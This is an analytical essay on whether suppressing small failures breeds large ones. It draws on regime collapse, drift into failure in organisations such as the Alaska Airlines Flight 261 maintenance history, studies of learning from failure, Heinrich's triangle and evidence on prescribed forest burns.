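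The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the revolutions of 1989, that people who oppose a dictatorship hide their opposition until enough others are protesting. An example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much the size of a protest can depend on one person. In a group of 100 citizens, one will protest alone, one will join a single protester, one will join two, and so on up to 99, so all 100 end up protesting. If the citizen who needed one other protester needs two instead, the protest stops at one person.

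This supports Taleb and Blyth's view that revolutions surprise everyone. It also makes a collapse weaker evidence of great hidden pressure, because the two crowds are almost identical.

Egypt's discontent was visible before the revolution. Workers organized about 700 strikes and protests in 2010, and an opposition youth movement had attracted 70,000 members on Facebook. Masoud (2011) remarks in *The Road to (and from) Liberation Square* that it had become easy to see why the revolution had to happen. Taleb told an interviewer that the Arab uprisings were predictable to those who knew the region, according to RealClearMarkets' *Taleb on Living With Black Swans* (2011). His article with Blyth, however, calls the final episode in Egypt unpredictable for all observers. The two statements are compatible if people can foresee fragility but not timing, although a forecast of collapse without a date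 can never be proved wrong.

Research suggests that how long a regime lasts depends heavily on how its rulers share power. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships 15 and single-party regimes 23. Studies disagree about whether repression reduces or increases protest. In the uprisings of 2011, the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen lost power. None of the eight Arab monarchies fell, although several allowed very little political change.

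Political turbulence has not reliably protected countries. Germany had about twenty cabinets between 1919 and 1933, and then Hitler took power. In 1974, a year before its civil war began, Lebanon would have done well on at least two of the five criteria, because its power was dispersed and it had recovered from a conflict in 1958. In Sweden, by contrast, the Social Democrats led almost every government from 1932 to 1976, and no upheaval followed.

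Some long periods of one-party or one-man rule also end quietly. Botswana's ruling party lost an election in 2024 after 58 years and handed over power, even though Taleb and Treverton had cited the country's reliance on diamonds as a source of fragility. Spain became a democracy after Franco's death. Taleb and Treverton explain that civil society had been growing out of sight under the dictatorship, but they offer no way to measure such growth in advance.

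### The 2015 ratings and later events

Taleb deserves credit for one forecast. *The Black Swan* (2007) named Syria and Saudi Arabia as calm dictatorships at greater risk of chaos than Italy, four years before Syria's war. The ratings Taleb and Treverton published in 2015 allow a broader check against the events in the table, which all came later.

| Country | View in 2015 | Later events |
|---|---|---|
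| Saudi Arabia | Fragile | Monarchy still in power in early 2026 |
| Egypt | Fragile | Same president a decade later |
| Venezuela | Fragile | Economy shrank by about three quarters, and millions left |
| Turkey | Moderately fragile | A coup attempt failed in 2016 |
| Italy | No signs of fragility | More changes of government, but no collapse |
| Lebanon | Robust | Government default in 2020, and the currency lost over 90% of its value |

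Venezuela and Italy fit the ratings well. The survival of the Saudi and Egyptian governments is only weak evidence against the ratings, because eleven years is a short time for rare events. If each government had a 2% chance of falling every year, both would last eleven years about 64% of the time. An outside attack would not test the theory cleanly either. Responsible Statecraft's *Are we on the precipice of World War III?* (2026) describes how Iran fired missiles at American bases in Saudi Arabia and other countries in March 2026, but suppressed dissent did not cause that attack.

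Lebanon is the clearest failure. In 2011 Taleb called it safer for investors than Saudi Arabia, according to *Nassim "Black Swan" Taleb* (2011). Its public debt already exceeded its yearly output, which should have counted against it under the debt criterion. Its central bank also held the currency at about 1,500 to the dollar from 1997 until that rate broke down in 2019. A supporter of the theory could therefore count Lebanon's collapse as a case of suppressed volatility, although Taleb and Treverton had presented the country as an example of the opposite.

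## Drift into failure in organisations

A company can gradually move towards disaster even when no one deliberately suppresses small failures, because each year without an accident makes a cheaper way of working look safe. Safety researchers call this "drift into failure". It is a form of margin erosion, and one of its best-known examples is an airliner crash caused by a worn-out nut in the tail.

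### Rasmussen's three boundaries

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation's way of working as a point that moves inside three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if the point crosses the first, the staff have more work than they can do if it crosses the second, and an accident may happen if it crosses the third.

Managers cut costs, which moves the organisation's operating point away from the boundary of economic failure. Workers find easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from the boundary of unacceptable workload. Both tend to move it towards the accident boundary. People also keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen likens to the random motion of gas molecules, and the variations that save money or effort tend to last. Staff can see what they spend and how hard they work, but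 they may not find out where the accident boundary is until they cross it.

*Going Solid*, which applies the model to patient safety, describes a system as stable when its operating point moves only slightly. By that standard, a hospital could be very stable even when that point is right beside the accident boundary.

Backup safeguards make that boundary even harder to see. Suppose a plant has 100 dangerous faults a year and three independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. A fault causes an accident only if every safeguard in service fails.

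| Safeguards in use | Expected accidents per year | Chance of ten years without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | Less than 0.01% |

Even if switching off one safeguard to save time makes accidents a hundred times as likely, a plant will probably still have a clean record ten years later. The staff could easily conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary and switch off another. Rasmussen argued that backup safeguards are likely to decay in this way under cost pressure, because breaching one has no immediate, visible effect.

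The danger of a shortcut also depends on what other people have done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, the ferry carried too many passengers, and managers put the crew under time pressure. Nobody making these decisions could easily see how they combined. Rasmussen argued that if someone had prevented the final mistake, another would very likely have set off the accident later. If so, preventing individual errors does little good while safety margins keep shrinking.

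### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker uses the crash as his main example of drift.

The angle of the plane's horizontal tail depended on a nut that travelled up and down a threaded rod called a jackscrew. Without enough grease, the nut's threads wear away. When Douglas, the manufacturer, launched the first aircraft of this family in the 1960s, it recommended greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours. After a year of flights, airlines reported more wear than expected, so Douglas added an "end play check", which measures the slack between nut and screw. Over time, the intervals between greasings and between checks both grew longer.

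| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between end play checks |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas's recommendation | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

Some of these increases could happen without anyone deciding that the jackscrew needed less care. From 1988, mechanics greased it at every eighth "A check", a routine inspection. When the time between A checks rose from 125 hours to 150 and then 200, the greasing interval rose with it. In 1996, the interval between end play checks rose from 26 months to 30, or 15%, but the flight hours between checks rose by 49%. The planes were evidently flying more each month, and the schedule no longer had a limit in flight hours.

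The longer greasing interval also made a single mistake more dangerous. If mechanics missed one greasing, the jackscrew would go 1,400 hours without fresh grease in 1985 and 5,100 hours after 1996. Dekker reports that the jackscrew from Flight 261 may have gone more than 5,000 hours without it.

The plane's nut was worn exactly to the limit of 0.040 inches at its last end play check, in 1997. A recheck gave a better reading, and the plane went back into service with the same nut. At Alaska's usual rate of about 320 flight hours a month, the plane would have had another check before the crash under either of the earlier intervals.

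Dekker argues that each extension of the maintenance intervals made sense to the people who approved it. They could measure the time and money it saved but not how much it reduced safety, and after every safe landing the last extension seemed harmless. In Dekker's account, no one broke any rules by lengthening the intervals, and the regulator agreed to the longer gaps between end play checks.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air crashes, was less forgiving. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2003) gives the probable cause as excessive wear from Alaska's insufficient lubrication, and lists the longer intervals and the regulator's approval of them as contributing causes. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports the board's finding that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had repeatedly allowed the extensions without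 good reason. The steps were not all small, since the last one lengthened the greasing interval by 59%. Dekker replies that such faults look obvious only after a crash, but a regulator can ask for wear data before approving an extension without foreseeing a crash.

More frequent greasing might not have been enough. The FAA's page on the lessons of the crash, *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, notes that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads.

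The case supports the tail claim, because longer intervals made a crash more likely. It does not settle the loss claim, which would require comparing the cost of crashes with the savings across the fleet. Cost pressure caused the drift, rather than suppression, and the lack of earlier crashes meant that little opposed that pressure.

### Drift, normalized deviance and normal accidents

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers came to regard it as an acceptable risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) explains that Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people redefine a violation as normal after it repeatedly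 fails to cause a disaster. It contrasts this with the theory that managers knowingly break safety rules when the benefits outweigh the costs.

Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, argued that catastrophic accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one quickly affects others. These "normal accidents", as he called them, can happen even when nobody's standards slip.

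The three theories call for different evidence:

- **Drift:** measurements taken before an accident show operations moving closer to a safety limit.
- **Normalization of deviance:** records show people noticing a breach of their own standard and later accepting it.
- **Normal accidents:** small faults combine in a way that nobody foresaw, in an organisation whose safeguards had not decayed.

Flight 261 fits the idea of drift into failure best. It is a poor example of a normal accident because the failure of one worn part was enough to bring down the plane.

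### A simulated confidence trap

*Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, a supplement to a paper on man-made disasters, describes a simulation in which a good safety record contributes to a disaster. It has five feedback loops:

1. People learn from common failures, which then become rarer.
2. As failures become rarer, the regulator trusts the operator more and accepts a smaller buffer against disaster.
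3. The operator gives up some safety to become more productive.
4. As failures become rarer, the industry updates its safety standards more slowly, while new uses and materials make the old standards less relevant.
5. Whistleblowers or a disaster raise the alarm, and the industry improves its practices.

Let O be the safety of the operator's work and I the quality of the industry's standards, each ideally 1. The likelihood of a disastrous event, L, moves gradually towards 1 − O × I. A disaster happens when L exceeds C, the capacity to prevent one.

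Suppose O and I are both 0.9. The danger, L, settles at 0.19, and a capacity, C, of 0.3 is enough to contain it. If O and I then both slip to 0.8, L rises to 0.36. Meanwhile, C may have fallen to 0.25 because of the regulator's trust. The simulated organisation then has a disaster because L exceeds C.

In this model, preventing small failures slows the operator's own drift. Failures cause downtime, which lowers productivity, and the operator sacrifices safety faster the further productivity falls below its target. Having fewer failures does harm only by affecting the regulator's trust and leaving standards outdated. A regulator that kept the buffer fixed and updated the standards on a schedule would therefore remove much of the danger without allowing more failures.

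The model's builders had to choose values for its 43 parameters, so it cannot show how often real organisations fall into the trap.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

Investigators usually look for drift after an accident, when they already know which changes mattered. They rarely investigate organisations that made the same changes and had no accident. Airlines often have good reason to lengthen maintenance intervals, for example when parts last longer than expected. If nine in ten airlines that had crashes had lengthened their intervals, but so had nine in ten of the others, this would be little evidence that longer intervals contributed to the crashes.

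*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports that supporters of Perrow's theory considered the idea of drift useful only in hindsight. Scott Snook investigated accidents with this objection in mind and developed the idea of "practical drift", in which parts of an organisation gradually become less coordinated, then fail when a sudden change requires them to work closely together again. This version is more specific because it predicts when a drifting organisation will fail. But Snook also drew his evidence from accidents that had already happened.

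Others reply that drift is predictable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that good design can prevent the move towards higher risk and that "leading indicators" can detect it during operations. A test would have to establish whether these indicators can detect it reliably.

After the Alaska crash, the FAA ordered all operators of MD-80s, the family that includes the MD-83, to inspect the planes' jackscrews, which provided some evidence about planes that had not crashed. AVM, an aviation maintenance magazine, reports that two other planes had severely worn nuts, and both belonged to Alaska. This suggests that the problem was specific to Alaska's maintenance rather than common to all MD-80s. To link the wear to drift, investigators would also need to know how often the other airlines greased their jackscrews.

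*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) rejects the idea of drift altogether, calling it a "mystifying construct". It argues that explanations based on drift treat an accident as a departure from some ideal, rational decision, and that they disregard democratic participation, engineering design and the economic reasons for optimization.

The first objection does not fit Dekker well, since he insists that the decisions were reasonable at the time, nor does the economic objection fit Rasmussen, whose model starts from cost pressure. The point about design is stronger, because the NTSB also blamed the crash on the lack of a fail-safe mechanism, and Dekker notes that the earlier DC-8 had two jackscrews. With a second jackscrew, the same neglect might have led to a repair instead of 88 deaths.

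### Measuring drift before an accident

To test for drift in advance, investigators would have to choose their measures and limits before they knew who would have an accident. Several measures are possible:

- the time between maintenance tasks, compared with the manufacturer's original recommendation
- the maintenance backlog, meaning how many safety tasks are overdue and by how long
- the number of alarms and other safeguards that staff have bypassed, and for how long
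- the rate at which critical parts wear.

Alaska could have measured wear from its end play checks, but no one required mechanics to track the readings. Suppose the slack in a nut grew from 0.010 to 0.030 inches over 5,000 flight hours. At that rate it would reach the limit of 0.040 inches in another 2,500 hours, so an interval of 9,550 hours would be too long. One reading would not have been enough because, according to Dekker, the checks gave widely varying results.

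Detecting drift requires comparing current practice with a fixed standard. In 1985, going 5,100 hours without greasing a jackscrew would have meant missing seven scheduled greasings, but after 1996 it meant missing one. Dekker points out that practices that have become normal no longer count as incidents, so nobody reports them. The number of reported incidents could therefore fall while the danger grows.

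*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses the safety case as its fixed standard. A safety case is the argument, made before a system goes into use, that the system will be safe. For example, an airport might let aircraft stray further from their intended path so that it can handle more traffic. If no accident follows, staff may not see this as a violation, but comparing it with the safety case would show that it is one.

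Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, measured how close running software was to a limit and whether it was moving towards it. The software retried failed requests, which can make them succeed but adds to the system's workload. In two test runs, 20 of 120 attempts (17%) were retries, well below a limit of 50%. The proportion had been falling in one run and rising in the other, which a single reading would have missed. Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20%, which brought the second run closer to it even though the software's behaviour had not changed. The method records changes in the limit separately from changes in behaviour, but Krasnovsky has not yet shown that approaching such a limit leads to real failures.

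Even with good records, a trend may become clear too late. Suppose a plant starts 50 units from its accident boundary. Each month, chance moves it about 5 units either way, and cost pressure moves it 1 unit closer. On average it reaches the boundary after 50 months. But the total effect of cost pressure takes 100 months to reach twice the typical total effect of chance, a common standard for ruling out luck. A manager who knew where the boundary was could act when the plant came within 20 units of it, whatever had moved it there.

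This supports Rasmussen's main advice to make boundaries visible and give people practice at working near them. He thought this could be safer than demanding very wide margins, which tend to shrink under pressure. People may also respond to a wider margin by taking more risk.

Researchers can follow an organisation in this way without waiting for an accident. *Visualizing healthcare system variability and resilience*, for example, used Rasmussen's model and data on patients' movements after discharge to study a Swedish psychiatric clinic over time. But a test of the whole theory would need many organisations. Suppose a firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, and drift triples that risk. If researchers followed 1,000 firms for five years and half of them were drifting, they could expect 7 or 8 accidents among the drifting firms and 2 or 3 among the rest, too few to rule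 out chance.

A practical test of whether a growing maintenance backlog is evidence of drift would count worn parts and failed safeguards, which are much more common than major accidents. Inspectors who didn't know each firm's maintenance history could examine the same parts at every firm. If firms with growing backlogs had no more worn parts or failed safeguards than the others, a growing backlog would be poor evidence of drift.

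## What is not learned when small failures become rare

An organisation with few small failures may be badly prepared for a large one, even if drift has not eroded its safety margins. Small failures reveal hidden faults, give people practice in responding and keep them alert to the danger. The same hazard may do more harm to an organisation that lacks this experience.

Suppose an office has a backup generator that breaks down once in 20 years on average, and nobody notices until the power next fails. With two power cuts a year, the generator is broken about 2% of the time. If the power company improves its lines until there is only one cut every ten years, the generator is broken about a third of the time. It is then about 14 times as likely to be broken when a hurricane hits, although hurricanes are no more common than before.

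The tail claim is true here, but an ordinary power cut leaves the office dark only about once in 30 years instead of once in 20. The loss claim is true only if hurricanes are frequent or costly enough to outweigh that benefit.

Sitkin (1992), in *Learning Through Failure*, called learning from minor failures "the strategy of small losses". The Systems Thinker's *Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance* cites this work in arguing that organisations that attend to small problems are more likely to avert big ones, especially where tasks are interconnected. In 2001 the safety researcher René Amalberti argued that cutting errors and breakdowns eventually stops making an almost totally safe transport system safer, and that cutting them further may do harm. Elvik explored this argument using Norway's railways and asked whether a system can become so safe that it provides too little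 information for further improvement.

### What a clean record can establish

A longer record without failures is stronger evidence that the failure rate is low. If each trial has a chance p of failing, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call 3/n the "rule of three" estimate of the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that bound is 0.3%, or about one in 333.

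*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) gives the rate of fatal airline accidents as about one in three million flights. An airline would need nine million flights without a fatal accident to show that its own rate was no higher, which would take about 25 years at 1,000 flights a day. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely over 25 years of new aircraft and new staff.

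Small failures are useful because they are common enough for managers to detect a change in the hazard quickly. Suppose a manager raises the alarm after at least 20 incidents in a period that normally has 13. Chance alone would trigger the alarm in about 4% of such periods, and a doubled hazard would trigger it in about 90%. The period would be about seven weeks at a plant that normally has 100 incidents a year, but 2.6 years at a plant that normally has five.

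If the yearly chance of a disaster has also doubled, from 1% to 2%, the chance of one is about 0.3% during the seven weeks and about 5% over 2.6 years.

Between 1986 and 1996, the nine largest US airlines together averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year, according to Haunschild and Sullivan's figures. By the manager's standard, a doubling in accidents would take more than four years to notice, while a doubling in serious incidents would take less than nine months. The incidents would be a useful early warning only if whatever made them more common also made accidents more likely.

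### Evidence that organisations learn from failure

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined more than 4,600 space launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, about 70% of the lessons from failure would remain after three years, compared with 4% of the lessons from success.

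The same research found that organisations learned little from small failures and near misses. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) illustrates this with two space shuttles. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little about the damage. A few months later, insulation broke off Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed, killing its crew of seven. Investigators then recommended 29 changes.

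Haunschild and Sullivan examined 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Airlines with more accidents and incidents in the previous three years tended to have a lower rate afterwards, especially if the causes varied. An airline executive told them about a pilot who took off without de-icing the plane and a separate accident in which mechanics left the covers off a plane's engines. Looking for a common cause, the airline found that its emphasis on leaving on time had encouraged both mistakes.

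But the benefit was small. Taken at face value, the main estimate implies that an airline would need about 1.2 million departures a year for each accident or incident to prevent a later one. A smaller airline would be better off with fewer failures, even though it would learn less. The largest airlines also seemed to learn more from the industry's experience than from the variety of their own failures.

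Even this modest effect may be partly an illusion. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a common statistical method, which predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures, finds learning in random data. If the record is divided into stretches that each end with a failure, every failure comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch, even when failures happen purely by chance. The method therefore estimates that past successes raise the risk of failure and, to offset this, that past failures lower it.

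The critique lists both the launch study and the airline study among those that used similar models, but it does not show that either is wrong. Haunschild and Sullivan may have avoided much of the problem by counting only events from the previous three years, which is close to what the critique recommends.

Applied to real US liver transplant records, the common method again gave strong evidence of learning, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. In a better test, after a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die too. The test covered the ten previous transplants, or about three months at the average pace, so it could have missed slower improvements.

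### Near misses that look like successes

People can learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that people judge near misses as successes and so feel safer. In their experiments, people who learned of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not, and their feeling of risk differed from the calculated risk.

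*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimated the danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect.

Airlines seem to have a milder version of the same bias. They changed their procedures after accidents, including other airlines', but responded to near misses only when the signs of major risk were obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016).

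Few studies directly compare learning from small and large failures. *All failures are not made equal* (Angeli, Meeus and Metz, 2021) compares them in companies that recalled medical devices between 2009 and 2018. A company's failures helped it prevent further failures of the same size, small or large, but not of the other size. If this is generally true, a company loses little knowledge about how to prevent large failures when it has fewer small ones.

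Some evidence from banks points the other way. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) describes a study by Kim and Miner in which banks learned more from other banks' near failures than from their actual failures. A bank that nearly fails survives, so others can see how it recovered. But nearly failing is serious trouble for a bank, so this is not much like learning from small mistakes.

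| Study | Evidence | Does it compare small and large failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Desai | Space launches | Partly, since it considers the size of failures, but its main comparison is with successes |
| Haunschild and Sullivan | US airlines | No, since it never tests whether incidents help prevent accidents |
| Dillon and Tinsley | Experiments on decisions | No, since it tests how people react to near misses |
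| Angeli and colleagues | Medical device recalls | Yes, and each kind helps prevent only its own kind |
| Kim and Miner | Banks | It compares near failures with failures, and near failures teach more |

### Heinrich's triangle and Texas City

The case for learning from small failures depends on small and large failures having the same causes. The best-known argument that they do comes from Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company employee who estimated in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle and often concluded that reducing the accidents at its base would also reduce the major injuries at its top.

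The ratio alone does not justify that conclusion. Most minor injuries might come from slips and cuts, while most deaths come from explosions. Handrails and gloves would then reduce the injuries without changing the risk of an explosion. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, describes system safety and workplace safety as "almost totally different fields".

The standard example is the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had relied on the site's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety, although it was a poor measure of the danger of fires and explosions. Better warnings came from at least eight serious incidents involving the same vent system in the previous decade, including releases of flammable vapour.

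In April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. According to Aubrey Daniels International's *Wanted*, Massey's chief executive said afterwards that the company's mines had fewer lost-time accidents than the industry as a whole. But safety violations had been accumulating at Upper Big Branch.

These two cases show that a company with a low injury rate can still have a disaster, but not that a low rate makes a disaster more likely, because many companies with low rates never have one. A company can also have a low rate because it fails to record injuries.

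Counting different kinds of small failure together can hide the informative ones. Suppose a refinery has 300 slips and cuts and 10 small gas leaks a year, and the leaks double to 20. By the same standard as before, someone who counts leaks separately would need 1.3 years to notice the increase, while someone who looks only at the total, which rises from 310 to 320, would need about 27 years. Preventing the slips and cuts would make the leaks easier to see in the total.

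### Learning without waiting for failures

Safety can keep improving after failures become rare. American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.8 in the early 1980s, according to figures that Haunschild and Sullivan cite. Better technology explains some of the decline. Hospitals have had many errors to learn from, yet Dahlin and colleagues find little or no improvement in the rate of deaths from error. The main obstacle there seems to be that people do not report and analyse errors.

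Near-miss reporting can replace some of the information that accidents used to provide. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. Confidentiality matters because people often stay silent when they expect managers to blame someone instead of looking for the cause, as Dahlin and colleagues explain.

But better reporting makes the counts harder to interpret. In 1984 the FAA introduced a computerised surveillance system, and the number of reported incidents rose substantially. A manager using the alarm described above might have concluded that flying had become more dangerous. Reports are therefore more reliable for finding particular faults than for measuring trends, unless investigators can correct for changes in how much people report.

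Flight Safety Foundation (2022) argues that as accidents and serious incidents become rarer, airlines need to learn from all their flights, including routine ones. For example, an airline can record where each plane touches down instead of waiting for one to run off the runway. If the touchdown point normally varies by about 150 metres from flight to flight, the airline could detect from about 20 landings that the average had moved 100 metres further along the runway. Because the airline records every landing, the data also include near misses that looked like successes.

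A pilot may never have an engine fail in flight, but can practice the emergency response in a simulator every year. Simulators are less useful for finding unknown faults. Haunschild and Sullivan point out that airlines cannot simulate every combination of events that might cause an accident, and a simulator's designers can include only the failures they have thought of.

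## Causing small failures on purpose: controlled burns, fault injection and stress tests

Some organisations go further than practising in simulators and cause small failures themselves. Foresters set fires, and software engineers switch off servers that customers are using. These two practices differ in purpose from each other and from bank stress tests, with which people often group them. A prescribed burn removes fuel that could feed a larger fire. Switching off a server shows whether the rest of the system can cope without it. A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, without causing any real losses.

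Evidence for one practice doesn't apply to another. A controlled burn reduces fuel even if nobody studies the result, whereas a fault-injection experiment in software is useless unless someone fixes the faults it reveals.

### Twenty years of burning and thinning

In a controlled burn, crews wait for light wind and suitably damp fuel, then light the fire in strips or let it creep against the wind. The fire burns needles, dead branches and small trees, but most large trees survive. A later wildfire then has less fuel and fewer small trees to carry it into the crowns of the large ones.

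The Fire and Fire Surrogate study began testing this in 2000 at 12 American sites. Researchers divided each site into areas of 9 to 29 hectares, then burned some, thinned some, burned and thinned others, and left the rest alone. *The national Fire and Fire Surrogate study* (Bernal, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) reports on the four sites that are still active. The table shows how conditions at the Californian site changed between 2001 and 2020. The last two columns come from a fire model, not from real wildfires.

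| Treatment | Litter and decayed matter, tonnes per hectare | Chance of flames reaching the crowns | Share of trees a wildfire would kill, by trunk area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +42 | +25 points | +5 points |
| Burned three times | −36 | −15 points | −31 points |
| Thinned | +24 | −23 points | −28 points |
| Thinned and burned | −53 | −35 points | −37 points |

All the plots had the same weather over the 20 years, so a changing climate cannot explain the differences between them. Comparisons of protected forests with their surroundings could not separate the effect of fuel from other factors as well.

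Burning did much less in Montana, where crews burned the plots only once, in 2002. A few years later, beetles killed many pines in the untreated plots and in those that had been burned but not thinned. By the end of the study, large dead wood had increased by about 27 tonnes per hectare in the untreated plots and 25 in the burned-only plots, but by less than 1 in the thinned ones. Burning therefore generally needs to be repeated.

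### What happens when a wildfire comes

In *Low-intensity fires mitigate the risk of high-intensity wildfires in California’s forests*, Wu, Sverdrup and colleagues (2023) used satellite records of real wildfires to compare square-kilometre patches that had burned at low intensity with unburned ones. They weighted the unburned patches so that, as a group, these matched the burned ones in terrain and in at least eight years of fire, weather and vegetation history.

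In conifer forests, a gentle fire reduced the risk of a high-intensity fire the following year by 64%, and some protection lasted at least six years. The risk of a fire of any intensity fell by only 16%.

Only 9.5% of the forest fires in the period were recorded as prescribed burns, so most of this evidence comes from wildfires that happened to stay mild. The conditions that kept the first fire mild, such as damp ground, might also keep the next one mild. Matching the patches reduces this problem but cannot rule it out.

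A later study by Iván Higuera-Mendieta and Marshall Burke also used mild wildfires as a stand-in for prescribed burns. Stanford's *Prescribed burns could cut California wildfire smoke by 10%* (2026) reports that the risk of very severe fire fell by 92% immediately after a mild one. Some protection lasted up to a decade and extended 5 kilometres into unburned land. In shrubland, the benefit faded within four years and very severe fires did not clearly decrease. This fits the weak case for blaming severe chaparral fires on fuel accumulation.

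In *Wildfire damages and the cost-effective role of forest fuel treatments*, Strabo, Bryan and Reimer studied 285 wildfires that ran into land the Forest Service had treated by burning or thinning. They divided each fire into directions from its starting point and compared directions in which it met a treatment with those in which it didn't, before and after the fire reached the treated land. Treatments reduced the burned area by 36% and the area burned at moderate to high severity by 26%. Treatments that included burning stopped fires better than thinning alone.

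Treatments also worked much better where firefighters were present. Without firefighters, treatments slowed a fire's spread only within the first half-kilometre. Crews can stop a fire more easily once it reaches ground with little fuel, so burning and suppression can work together.

Other studies of prescribed burning are less encouraging. *Trends and Gaps in Prescribed Burning Research* reports that burning slightly protected houses in one analysis, but made crown fires and house losses more likely in another that used the full dataset. *Landscape-level effectiveness of fuel treatments in a forest-dominated ecosystem* (Choi, Lagos and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations of East Texas, burning did less to limit fires that crossed the edge of the treated area than fires that stayed inside it.

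### Smoke from burns that no wildfire reaches

A prescribed burn always produces smoke, but it prevents smoke only if a wildfire arrives before the fuel grows back. Kreider, Urbanski and Fargione (2026), in *Prescribed fire is unlikely to reduce net PM2.5 emissions in most locations*, turn this into a condition for fine smoke particles. Burning reduces the total only if

T < p(R + L).

Here T is the smoke from a controlled burn of one hectare, divided by the smoke an untreated hectare would produce in a wildfire, and p is the chance that a wildfire reaches the treated hectare within ten years. If one does, R is the proportion by which the earlier burn reduces the wildfire's smoke on that hectare, and L is the number of hectares of wildfire that the burn prevents elsewhere.

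The median estimates are T = 0.48, p = 0.07, R = 0.56 and L = 0.27. The right-hand side is then about 0.06, so burning produces more than eight times as much smoke as it prevents. Kreider and colleagues applied realistic values to earlier studies of 73 places and found that burning increased smoke in 72 of them. Nearly all the studies that had reported a reduction had treated a later wildfire as certain. *Effect of recent prescribed burning and land management on wildfire burn severity* (Kelp, Burke and colleagues, 2025), one of the re-estimated studies, had reported a 14% net reduction.

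In Higuera-Mendieta and Burke's simulations of California's conifer forests, by contrast, burning 500,000 acres a year from 2010 would have raised smoke by about half in the early years but reduced it by about 10% over the whole decade. The decade ended with the state's two worst smoke years on record, so wildfires would have reached an unusually large amount of treated land.

The two studies also differ over how far the benefits spread. With the median values of T and p, burning would reduce smoke only if R + L exceeded 6.9, and the median estimates of R and L add up to only 0.83. Milder fires up to 5 kilometres away could make up the difference, since nearly 100 square kilometres lie within that distance of a one-kilometre square. Whether burning reduces smoke in California therefore depends heavily on whether the effect on neighbouring land is real and whether prescribed burns would also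 produce it.

More smoke does not have to cause more illness, because crews can burn when the wind will carry smoke away from towns. But Kreider and colleagues calculate that each kilogram of smoke from these burns would have to be 9 to 16 times less harmful than wildfire smoke to offset the increase. They also cite an estimate that Californian fires before 1800 released six times as many fine particles a year as those of 2000–2023. If that is right, the loss claim is false for California when loss is measured in tonnes of smoke, even though suppression has made some forests burn more severely.

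The case for treatment looks stronger in dollar terms. Strabo and colleagues' published estimate, as reported by Grist, is that each dollar spent avoids $3.73 of harm, after allowing for treatments that no fire reaches. According to UC Davis, the avoided damage came to about $2.8 billion, half of it from less wildfire smoke and $895 million from buildings saved. If the same proportions apply to every treatment, saving buildings would alone return about $1.20 per dollar. The estimate leaves out smoke from the burns themselves, and including it would lower the return.

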